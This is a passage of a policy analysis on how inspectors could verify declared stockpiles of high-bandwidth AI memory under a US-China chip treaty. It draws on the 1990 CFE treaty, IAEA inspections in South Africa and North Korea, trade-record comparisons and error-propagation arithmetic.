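A baseline date before the talks became public gives buyers the least reason to rush their purchases. But nobody can inspect a past inventory, and smuggled goods leave few records for reconstructing one. Companies that bought too late would be tempted to backdate their purchases. The parties would also have to agree on when the talks became public, which is as contentious as choosing the signal date for an export control. Each government also knew its own plans before the press did.

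Using two dates would avoid most of these problems. Each party would declare its full inventory at signature, but could keep without restriction only as much as it held on an earlier reference date. For each type of memory, the declaration would also need to state the amounts received, used and lost since the reference date. Governments could announce the reference date when they announce the talks, so that buyers would know that later purchases would bring no advantage. Any stock above the amount held on the reference date could go into sealed storage or into monitored accelerators.

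None of these dates removes the motive to buy in case the talks fail. A Chinese company that expects a collapse followed by tighter export controls benefits from every extra stack of HBM, declared or not. American companies could stockpile much more easily because they can buy HBM legally. Even declared stocks matter because they shorten the time a party would need to expand after leaving the treaty. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would allow the United States and China to cap annual chip production.

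### Soviet equipment moved before the 1990 treaty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is a good test of whether negotiating a treaty changes the stocks it will count. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it on 19 November 1990. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, along with limited numbers of aircraft and helicopters (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The limits applied only west of the Ural Mountains. The timing of the count was also known in advance. In March 1990, a British minister told Parliament that the two sides would formally exchange data when they signed the treaty (Hansard, 1990).

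The parties exchanged their figures in Vienna the day before signing. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, alarmed US officials told President Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items lower than the 1988 data implied. Soviet diplomats replied that the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and sent another 8,000 east. Seven months later, the *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) gave a much higher number for the tanks the Soviet Union had moved.

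| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved east of the Urals, January 1989 to signature | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 | 57,300 |
| Of these, given to units in the east | 8,000 | 11,200 | 1,600 | 20,800 |
| Of these, stored | 8,400 | 4,700 | 16,400 | 29,500 |
| Of these, kept for replacement and repair | None | None | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Declared west of the Urals, November 1990 | 20,694 | 29,348 | 13,828 | 63,870 |
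| Soviet pledge to destroy or convert, 1991–1995 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,000 | 14,500 |

The Soviet Union had therefore moved almost as much equipment out of the treaty area as it declared inside it. It had moved nearly twice as much artillery as it declared. The number of sites that inspectors could visit also fell, from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, because some units no longer had equipment that the treaty covered.

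The treaty was only one cause of the move. A US congressional report, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced as *The CFE Treaty*, also attributes the move to Soviet troop cuts and agreements to withdraw from Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany. But it concludes that the Soviet military was partly trying to avoid destroying the equipment. American officials had predicted that the treaty would require the destruction of some 100,000 Soviet items, and more than half of these had left Europe. As with chipmaking tools, nobody can observe how much would have moved if no limits had been expected.

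Secrecy explains little of the surprise. Five weeks before the data exchange, the Soviet foreign minister had sent Washington a letter listing the removed equipment, and a Soviet general had described many of the movements at a Pentagon press conference. The treaty didn't cover the area east of the Urals. A treaty on AI chips would have the same weakness if a party could move its memory to a country outside the agreement before the cut-off date.

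Reclassifying equipment caused a separate dispute. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union had transferred 6,289 items to naval infantry, coastal defence, civil defence and rocket forces. The Soviets argued, for instance, that the treaty didn't apply to naval units. An AI treaty that exempted military computing would encourage similar transfers, so the declaration should define memory by its type, regardless of who owns it. The MIRI draft counts sensitive sites but allows less intrusive inspection there, which is better than exempting them.

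The other governments used ratification as leverage, and many, including the United States, suspended it. In December 1990, a British minister said that Moscow had answered questions about the equipment only with "partial information" (Hansard). In February 1991, Washington warned that NATO might not continue new talks on troop numbers (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

Two Soviet statements on 14 June 1991 settled the matter. In one, Moscow promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 items east of the Urals by the end of 1995, equal to about a quarter of what it had moved. The promise covered any equipment of the right types in that region, so the army could meet it with its oldest weapons. The Soviet Union's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) limited what the naval and rocket forces could hold west of the Urals. It set those limits at the levels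 the Soviet Union had declared for the day of signature, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*.

Moscow also agreed to report the location and amount of equipment stored at each site as of 1 July 1991, in effect a late baseline declaration for an area the treaty left out. It promised to store tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery separately, not in sets that would equip a whole military formation. An AI treaty could similarly require HBM stacks, processor dies and crated bonders to be kept at different sites, so that turning them into accelerators would be slower and easier to notice.

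This case shows a government rearranging its weapons during talks, but not buying more. It is therefore stronger evidence that parties will move goods out of the count than that they will stockpile. The time available is still worrying, because the talks lasted about two years and the treaty took almost two more to enter into force, while Chinese firms bought millions of stacks in the 153 days before the HBM ban. HBM is also much easier to move than tanks.

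### How consent changes the incentives

A treaty party would probably hide less than a country under export controls does. China never agreed to the HBM ban, and Huawei had nothing to gain by telling Washington how much memory it had. A treaty party has chosen to join, and it may benefit if others believe its declaration. Under the MIRI draft, AI chip sales between parties would normally be approved, but sales to outsiders would not. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifying how buyers use exported chips could replace some of today's sweeping bans. A Chinese company that could legally buy new accelerators would have much less use for a hidden stockpile of HBM2E.

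The Soviet Union's behaviour in 1991 fits this argument. American officials thought Moscow needed the agreement on troop numbers more than NATO did, because it was already withdrawing its forces from Eastern Europe. Moscow published figures for equipment that the treaty did not require it to declare.

But a party can gain even more if others believe a false declaration, and an honest declaration gives rivals information they can use. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns AI clusters less sensitive than information about how they are used, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A count of stockpiled memory may be more sensitive than a list of clusters, because it would show how many months China could keep making accelerators if the treaty collapsed. American officials could use that number to plan the next export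 control.

A government's consent also doesn't guarantee that its companies will cooperate. Beijing might want a complete declaration while Huawei, a distributor or a smuggler wanted to leave some memory out of it. Amnesties and payments are useful mainly for these owners, and would do little about a government that had decided to hide its own stockpile.

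## Checking whether a declared stockpile is complete

A party can accurately describe every warehouse it declares and still leave one out. Inspectors who count the stacks in the declared warehouses will confirm that the declaration is correct without learning that it is incomplete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, ran into this problem in the early 1990s. In a transcript from PNNL, an American national laboratory, IAEA inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls his colleagues concluding that "Correctness is not good enough, completeness is where we need to go."

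To test whether a declaration is complete, inspectors need an independent estimate of what the party should hold. For HBM, they could work through five steps.

| Step | Access needed | What it can detect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rebuild purchases from suppliers' shipment records | Sales records and serial numbers from memory makers and distributors | Purchases the party left out | Smuggled stacks appear under another customer's name |
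| 2. Subtract documented use and losses | Production, test and scrap records from packaging firms | Claims to have used more memory than the finished accelerators explain | Nobody can recount scrap after its destruction |
| 3. Compare the remainder with the declaration | The declaration and an agreed margin of error | A shortfall or surplus larger than the margin | Errors from the first two steps can hide a large stock |
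| 4. Count a random sample on site | Entry to declared stores, with test equipment | Missing, broken or fake stacks | It covers only declared stores |
| 5. Investigate the difference | Old records, staff and undeclared sites | Hidden stores, or honest mistakes | The party can refuse |

A shortfall in step 3 means that the party has declared fewer stacks than the records imply. A surplus means that it received unrecorded memory or lost less in production than its records show. A surplus can be good news, since an amnesty for smuggled memory should produce one. The most worrying case is smuggled memory that stays undeclared. It appears on neither side of the calculation, so the totals can match even when such a stock exists.

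### Suppliers' records and serial numbers

The sales records of Samsung, China's main supplier, would be the most useful for step 1. Samsung would have less to fear from disclosing lawful sales than a smuggler would from disclosing illegal ones, but inspectors would probably need South Korea's help to get the records, even if South Korea weren't a party to the treaty.

Records are also lost over time. IAEA safeguards agreements require nuclear operators to keep records for only five years. If memory companies followed the same rule, they could start discarding their 2024 records in 2029. As soon as talks begin, governments could ask suppliers to preserve their records, even before anyone agrees on who may read them.

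A recent smuggling case shows that serial numbers can help trace equipment. On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a server rack with 72 of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre, having identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later, the rack's Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had traced the numbers to a Malaysian customer that received the equipment in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte didn't know how the rack then reached Shanghai.

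The serial numbers led only to the last buyer in the manufacturer's files. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had obtained export permits and a signed promise not to divert the equipment. Malaysia's trade minister responded by urging Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its records on them. If the importing country's government has to ask for such records publicly, a treaty inspectorate shouldn't expect to get them without a legal right to them.

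HBM stacks can carry similar information. JESD235, the industry standard that covers HBM2E, defines an electronic ID that records a stack's maker, week of manufacture and serial number, and that test equipment can read. If Samsung recorded which customer received each serial number, inspectors could replace much of the arithmetic with a list. They would cross off every stack they found in a store, an accelerator or a scrap bin, and the declaring party would have to explain any that remained.

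The list is less useful if the maker recorded only which production lot went to each customer, because a lot number shows where a stack came from but not which stacks from that lot are missing. Sales through distributors may also be hard to trace, because Samsung's records may stop at the distributor, as Gigabyte's did in Malaysia.

### Comparing trade records

If suppliers won't cooperate, inspectors can compare two countries' records of the same trade. Suppose Malaysia records $100 million of memory exports to China, while China records $160 million of memory imports from Malaysia. The extra $60 million could be memory that exporters declared as other goods.

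A mismatch between China's import records and its trading partners' export records could have innocent causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. China may list Malaysia as the origin of goods that travelled through Singapore, while Malaysia lists Singapore as their destination. Inspectors should therefore compare weights and numbers of items as well as values, over a period long enough for late deliveries to even out.

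Published figures for Taiwan's exports to Malaysia show how easily such a comparison can go wrong. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $3.4 million in March 2023. Its later article, *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025), gave $1.96 billion for graphics processors (GPUs) in the same month. The totals are close, but a rise of 3,400 percent implies about $56 million in March 2023, sixteen times the first article's figure. The two series probably cover different goods.

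The later article also describes the goods as Malaysian imports, although the figures come from Taiwan's trade agency. Both articles use Taiwan's data, so comparing them does not check an export record against a separate import record.

Company accounts can create another false mismatch. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia had begun to report revenue by the customer's billing address instead of where the goods went. A shipment to Malaysia that a Singapore office paid for would look like a sale to Singapore.

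The most informative comparison so far is between imports and a count at the destination. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses the difference of 50,000 as evidence of possible smuggling to China. Some of those GPUs could have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were diverted. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

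Epoch AI also made two estimates of how many smuggled chips China had received by the end of 2025. The first, based on cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, is about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second, based on evidence from resellers inside China, is about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the same cases appear in both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. The first also assumes that investigators discovered about a quarter of the diverted chips, a rate that Epoch AI based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

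False descriptions can make comparing two countries' trade records useless. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 30 AI servers, worth $12.2 million, in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The exporter had declared them as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If the importer had used the same description, the records would have matched. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found diverted chips in trade and procurement records, but warned that its count is almost certainly too low, partly because it includes only chips that the documents name.

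A mismatch in trade records is thus a good reason to visit a warehouse, while a match is weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

### South Africa's old production records

The best precedent for reconstructing a stockpile's size from old records is the IAEA's work in South Africa. South Africa concluded its inspection agreement on 16 September 1991 and declared its nuclear material as of 30 September. It had been enriching uranium without inspection since the 1970s, so the IAEA had to check the declared stock against about fifteen years of production it had never observed.

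The calculation was a mass balance. Natural uranium contains a known share of the isotope uranium-235. An enrichment plant concentrates that isotope in one stream and leaves a depleted stream behind, but it doesn't create or destroy any. The amount of uranium-235 that entered the plant should therefore equal the amount that came out, apart from losses.

South Africa first offered the operating records of one closed plant. The inspectors found these insufficient and also obtained accounting records, import figures and electricity consumption data, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). Many records went back to the mid-1970s and, "fortunately, had not been destroyed." South Africa withheld the shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers' identities.

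The balance didn't close at first. One likely reason was that the plant's managers had measured the depleted uranium carelessly because it was worth little. The inspectors returned four times and examined many thousands of records, including technical reports on chemical losses specific to that plant. By September 1993 they had greatly reduced the discrepancy, as the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) explains. They had also calculated that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with the declared amount.

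During this work, in March 1993, South Africa announced that it had once built nuclear weapons. It had melted down the weapons uranium and returned it to civilian stores ten days before the inspection agreement took effect, so the declaration already included it. In 1992 the inspectors had reported no evidence of missing material, although nobody had told them what the uranium had been used for. The announcement did not change that conclusion. An inventory can therefore be complete without a full account of where the material has been, which supports letting owners declare smuggled memory without naming its source.

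Most of these methods would work for HBM. Inspectors can compare purchases with finished accelerators, and check both against factory capacity. They can also check purchases of supplies that a company uses in proportion to its output. Every package needs a substrate, the small board at its base, whether or not the package works. A company that claims to have attempted 816,000 packages to ship 653,000 should have bought at least 816,000 substrates.

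Inspectors could also use serial numbers to check a declared stockpile, as they did in South Africa. The country had kept logbooks for the nuclear weapons it built, and inspectors found that the numbers on the remaining components matched them. But it had kept no record of the natural and depleted uranium it used in experimental devices, because it regarded them as ordinary metals. Failed accelerator packages may present the same problem, since a packaging firm has little reason before a treaty to keep a careful record of the memory in its scrap.

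### How a 5 percent error grows

A 5 percent error in a count of 13 million purchased stacks is 650,000 stacks, enough for about 81,000 packages at eight stacks each. That error is a much larger share of the stacks that remain, because far fewer remain than were purchased.

Suppose, for simplicity, that Huawei received all 13 million stacks and lost 2 percent before packaging. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, SemiAnalysis's shipment estimates imply that Huawei used 9.8 million stacks in 2024 and 2025, so about 2.9 million should remain. An error of 650,000 stacks would be 22 percent of the remaining stockpile.

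The other inputs add errors of their own. The ranges below are assumptions about what inspectors might achieve with good access.

| Input | Assumed value | Error | Effect on the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks bought | 13 million | 5 percent | ±650,000 |
| Packaging yield | 80 percent | 5 percentage points | ±610,000 |
| Accelerators made | 1.3 million | 2 percent | ±200,000 |
| Scrap before packaging | 2 percent of purchases | 1 percentage point | ±130,000 |

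If the errors are independent, some will cancel out. The usual method is to square them, add the squares and take the square root, which gives about ±930,000 stacks. If every error points the same way, the total is 1.6 million stacks. A party that supplies false production records can make several errors point the same way, in which case the larger figure is safer to use.

Yield is the easiest number to misuse. Each percentage point represents about 120,000 stacks, so a company that achieved 80 percent but claimed 75 could hide roughly 650,000, as many as the entire 5 percent error in purchases. Inspectors should ask for the original test results of individual packages, because a monthly average is much easier to alter.

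### What a treaty could tolerate

A treaty has to specify how large a shortfall justifies an accusation. If inspectors were 95 percent confident that their estimate was within 930,000 stacks of the truth, and challenged any larger shortfall, they would wrongly challenge an honest party about once in forty cases. But a party that hid exactly 930,000 stacks would go unchallenged about half the time. Inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of catching a party only if it hid at least about 1.7 million stacks, enough for 170,000 working Ascend 910Cs at ten stacks each.

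The next table reverses the calculation and gives the accuracy inspectors would need to detect hidden stocks of different sizes with the same probability.

| Hidden stock to be caught, in working 910Cs | Stacks | Largest acceptable error in the remainder | Share of 13 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | ±54,000 | 0.4% |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | ±270,000 | 2.1% |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | ±540,000 | 4.2% |
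| 170,000 | 1,700,000 | ±930,000 | 7.1% |
| 300,000 | 3,000,000 | ±1,630,000 | 13% |

A limit of 100,000 accelerators looks achievable. Reducing the error in purchases to 2 percent and the error in yield to three percentage points would bring the total error to about ±510,000. A limit of 10,000 would require nearly perfect records, or serial numbers for almost every stack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty implies a reporting threshold of 80 HBM2E stacks, which is still useful as a legal duty but could not be enforced with this kind of calculation.

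Hidden memory for 170,000 accelerators could add about 4 percent to China's computing power. If a 910C does half the work of an H100, 170,000 of them equal 85,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around 2 million. The uncertainty about smuggled chips is fifteen times as large as the possible addition from hidden memory, so an inspectorate with limited staff should look for finished accelerators first.

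### Counting a sample

Inspectors don't have to test every declared stack. If a fraction f of the trays in a store contain missing or fake memory, and inspectors open n trays at random, the probability of finding at least one bad tray is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the trays are bad, opening 59 gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad tray. If 1 percent are bad, they need to open about 300 for the same chance. Inspectors should sample whole trays, because a cheat could put all the fakes in a few of them. They also have to choose the trays themselves and test some of the memory stacks electrically, since a broken stack can look the same as a working one.

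Nuclear inspectors rely on the same mathematics. North Korea's inspection agreement with the IAEA lists random sampling among the agency's methods, along with containment, keeping material inside a closed area so that inspectors can account for it. In South Africa the IAEA checked the physical inventory at different sites almost simultaneously. That precaution matters even more for HBM, because a company could move a million stacks between warehouses overnight and have inspectors count them twice.

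### North Korea's refused sites

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. It presented the plutonium and the liquid waste. If this were true, the two should have matched each other and the fuel's recorded time in the reactor. The IAEA took samples and by July had found that they matched neither each other nor the recorded time, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

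The samples contradicted the declaration but didn't show how much plutonium was missing. The IAEA could say only that it might be "grams or kilograms." To find out, the agency needed samples from two sites it believed held nuclear waste. According to a United Nations account, American satellite images showed that North Korea had camouflaged the sites, including by planting trees. Inspectors briefly visited one building in September 1992, but later information indicated that it had an underground level they hadn't seen.

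North Korea refused further access, saying that the sites were military and objecting that the IAEA had used information from another country. The IAEA requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement. About a decade later, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* still described the agency as unable to verify the 1992 declaration.

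Sampling worked because plutonium and its waste retain physical traces of how they were made. Memory has no isotopic signature, and inspectors can't learn from testing one stack how many others its owner bought. The nearest substitute is to look for dates that conflict with the declaration. If a party declares that it used its last HBM2E in 2026, and inspectors find a 910C assembled in 2028 with Samsung memory from 2024, the declaration was either a mistake or a lie. As with the plutonium samples, inspectors still wouldn't know the size of the hidden stock.

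The legal lessons carry over more directly. A treaty should state in advance that inspectors may visit undeclared and military sites and may act on other governments' intelligence. It also needs much shorter deadlines, because a country could move its memory chips in an afternoon. Nearly five months passed between the limited visit and the formal request for a special inspection, but buried nuclear waste is hard to remove in that time without leaving traces.

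### Why memory is easier to hide than bonders

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that the rack later found in Shanghai would be hard to smuggle because of its size and weight, according to *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*. HBM is far easier to move. A stack is 10 by 11 millimetres and about 0.8 millimetres thick, and weighs roughly a fifth of a gram if it is mostly silicon. The 650,000 stacks in a 5 percent error would weigh about 130 kilograms and have a volume of 55 litres. Even if protective trays took up thirty times as much space, everything would fit in a van.

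Stored memory also uses no power and gives off no heat or radiation, and a dry cabinet in an ordinary office can hold thousands of stacks. Satellites would not help find it, so inspectors would have to depend on purchase records, informants and chance discoveries.

Few companies make TC bonders, so the makers' sales and service records provide a good starting list, and there are few enough machines to count individually. A working bonder is easier to find than one in a crate because it needs electricity, a clean room, trained engineers, spare parts and a steady supply of memory dies. But an owner can put an undeclared machine among similar ones in a legitimate packaging plant. Missing a few would matter, because about eight bonders might be enough to make 2 million HBM stacks a year.

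Inspectors would probably have the best chance of catching hidden memory at the packaging line, because far fewer sites can attach memory stacks to a processor than can store them. At every declared line, they could read each stack's identity before assembly and reject any undeclared ones. The declaring party would then need a secret packaging line to use a hidden stockpile.

### Ageing and obsolescence

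Hidden memory loses value over time, though physical decay is probably the smaller cause. Moisture and oxidation can damage a stack's tiny solder connections, so poor storage could lower packaging yields. If the yield fell from 80 to 70 percent, 2 million stacks would supply 175,000 accelerators instead of 200,000. An owner who kept the memory sealed and dry would probably lose less.

Obsolescence matters more, since two million HBM2E stacks provide only as much bandwidth as about 680,000 HBM3E stacks. Newer processors such as Huawei's 950DT can't use HBM2E, so a party hiding those stacks would also have to keep making an older accelerator or hide a supply of its dies.

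A treaty has some room for error at the start, because an uncertainty of 1.7 million HBM2E stacks would be serious in the first year but much less so after five years of normal progress in AI hardware. If the treaty limited new chips, however, progress would slow, and any hidden memory would stay useful for longer.
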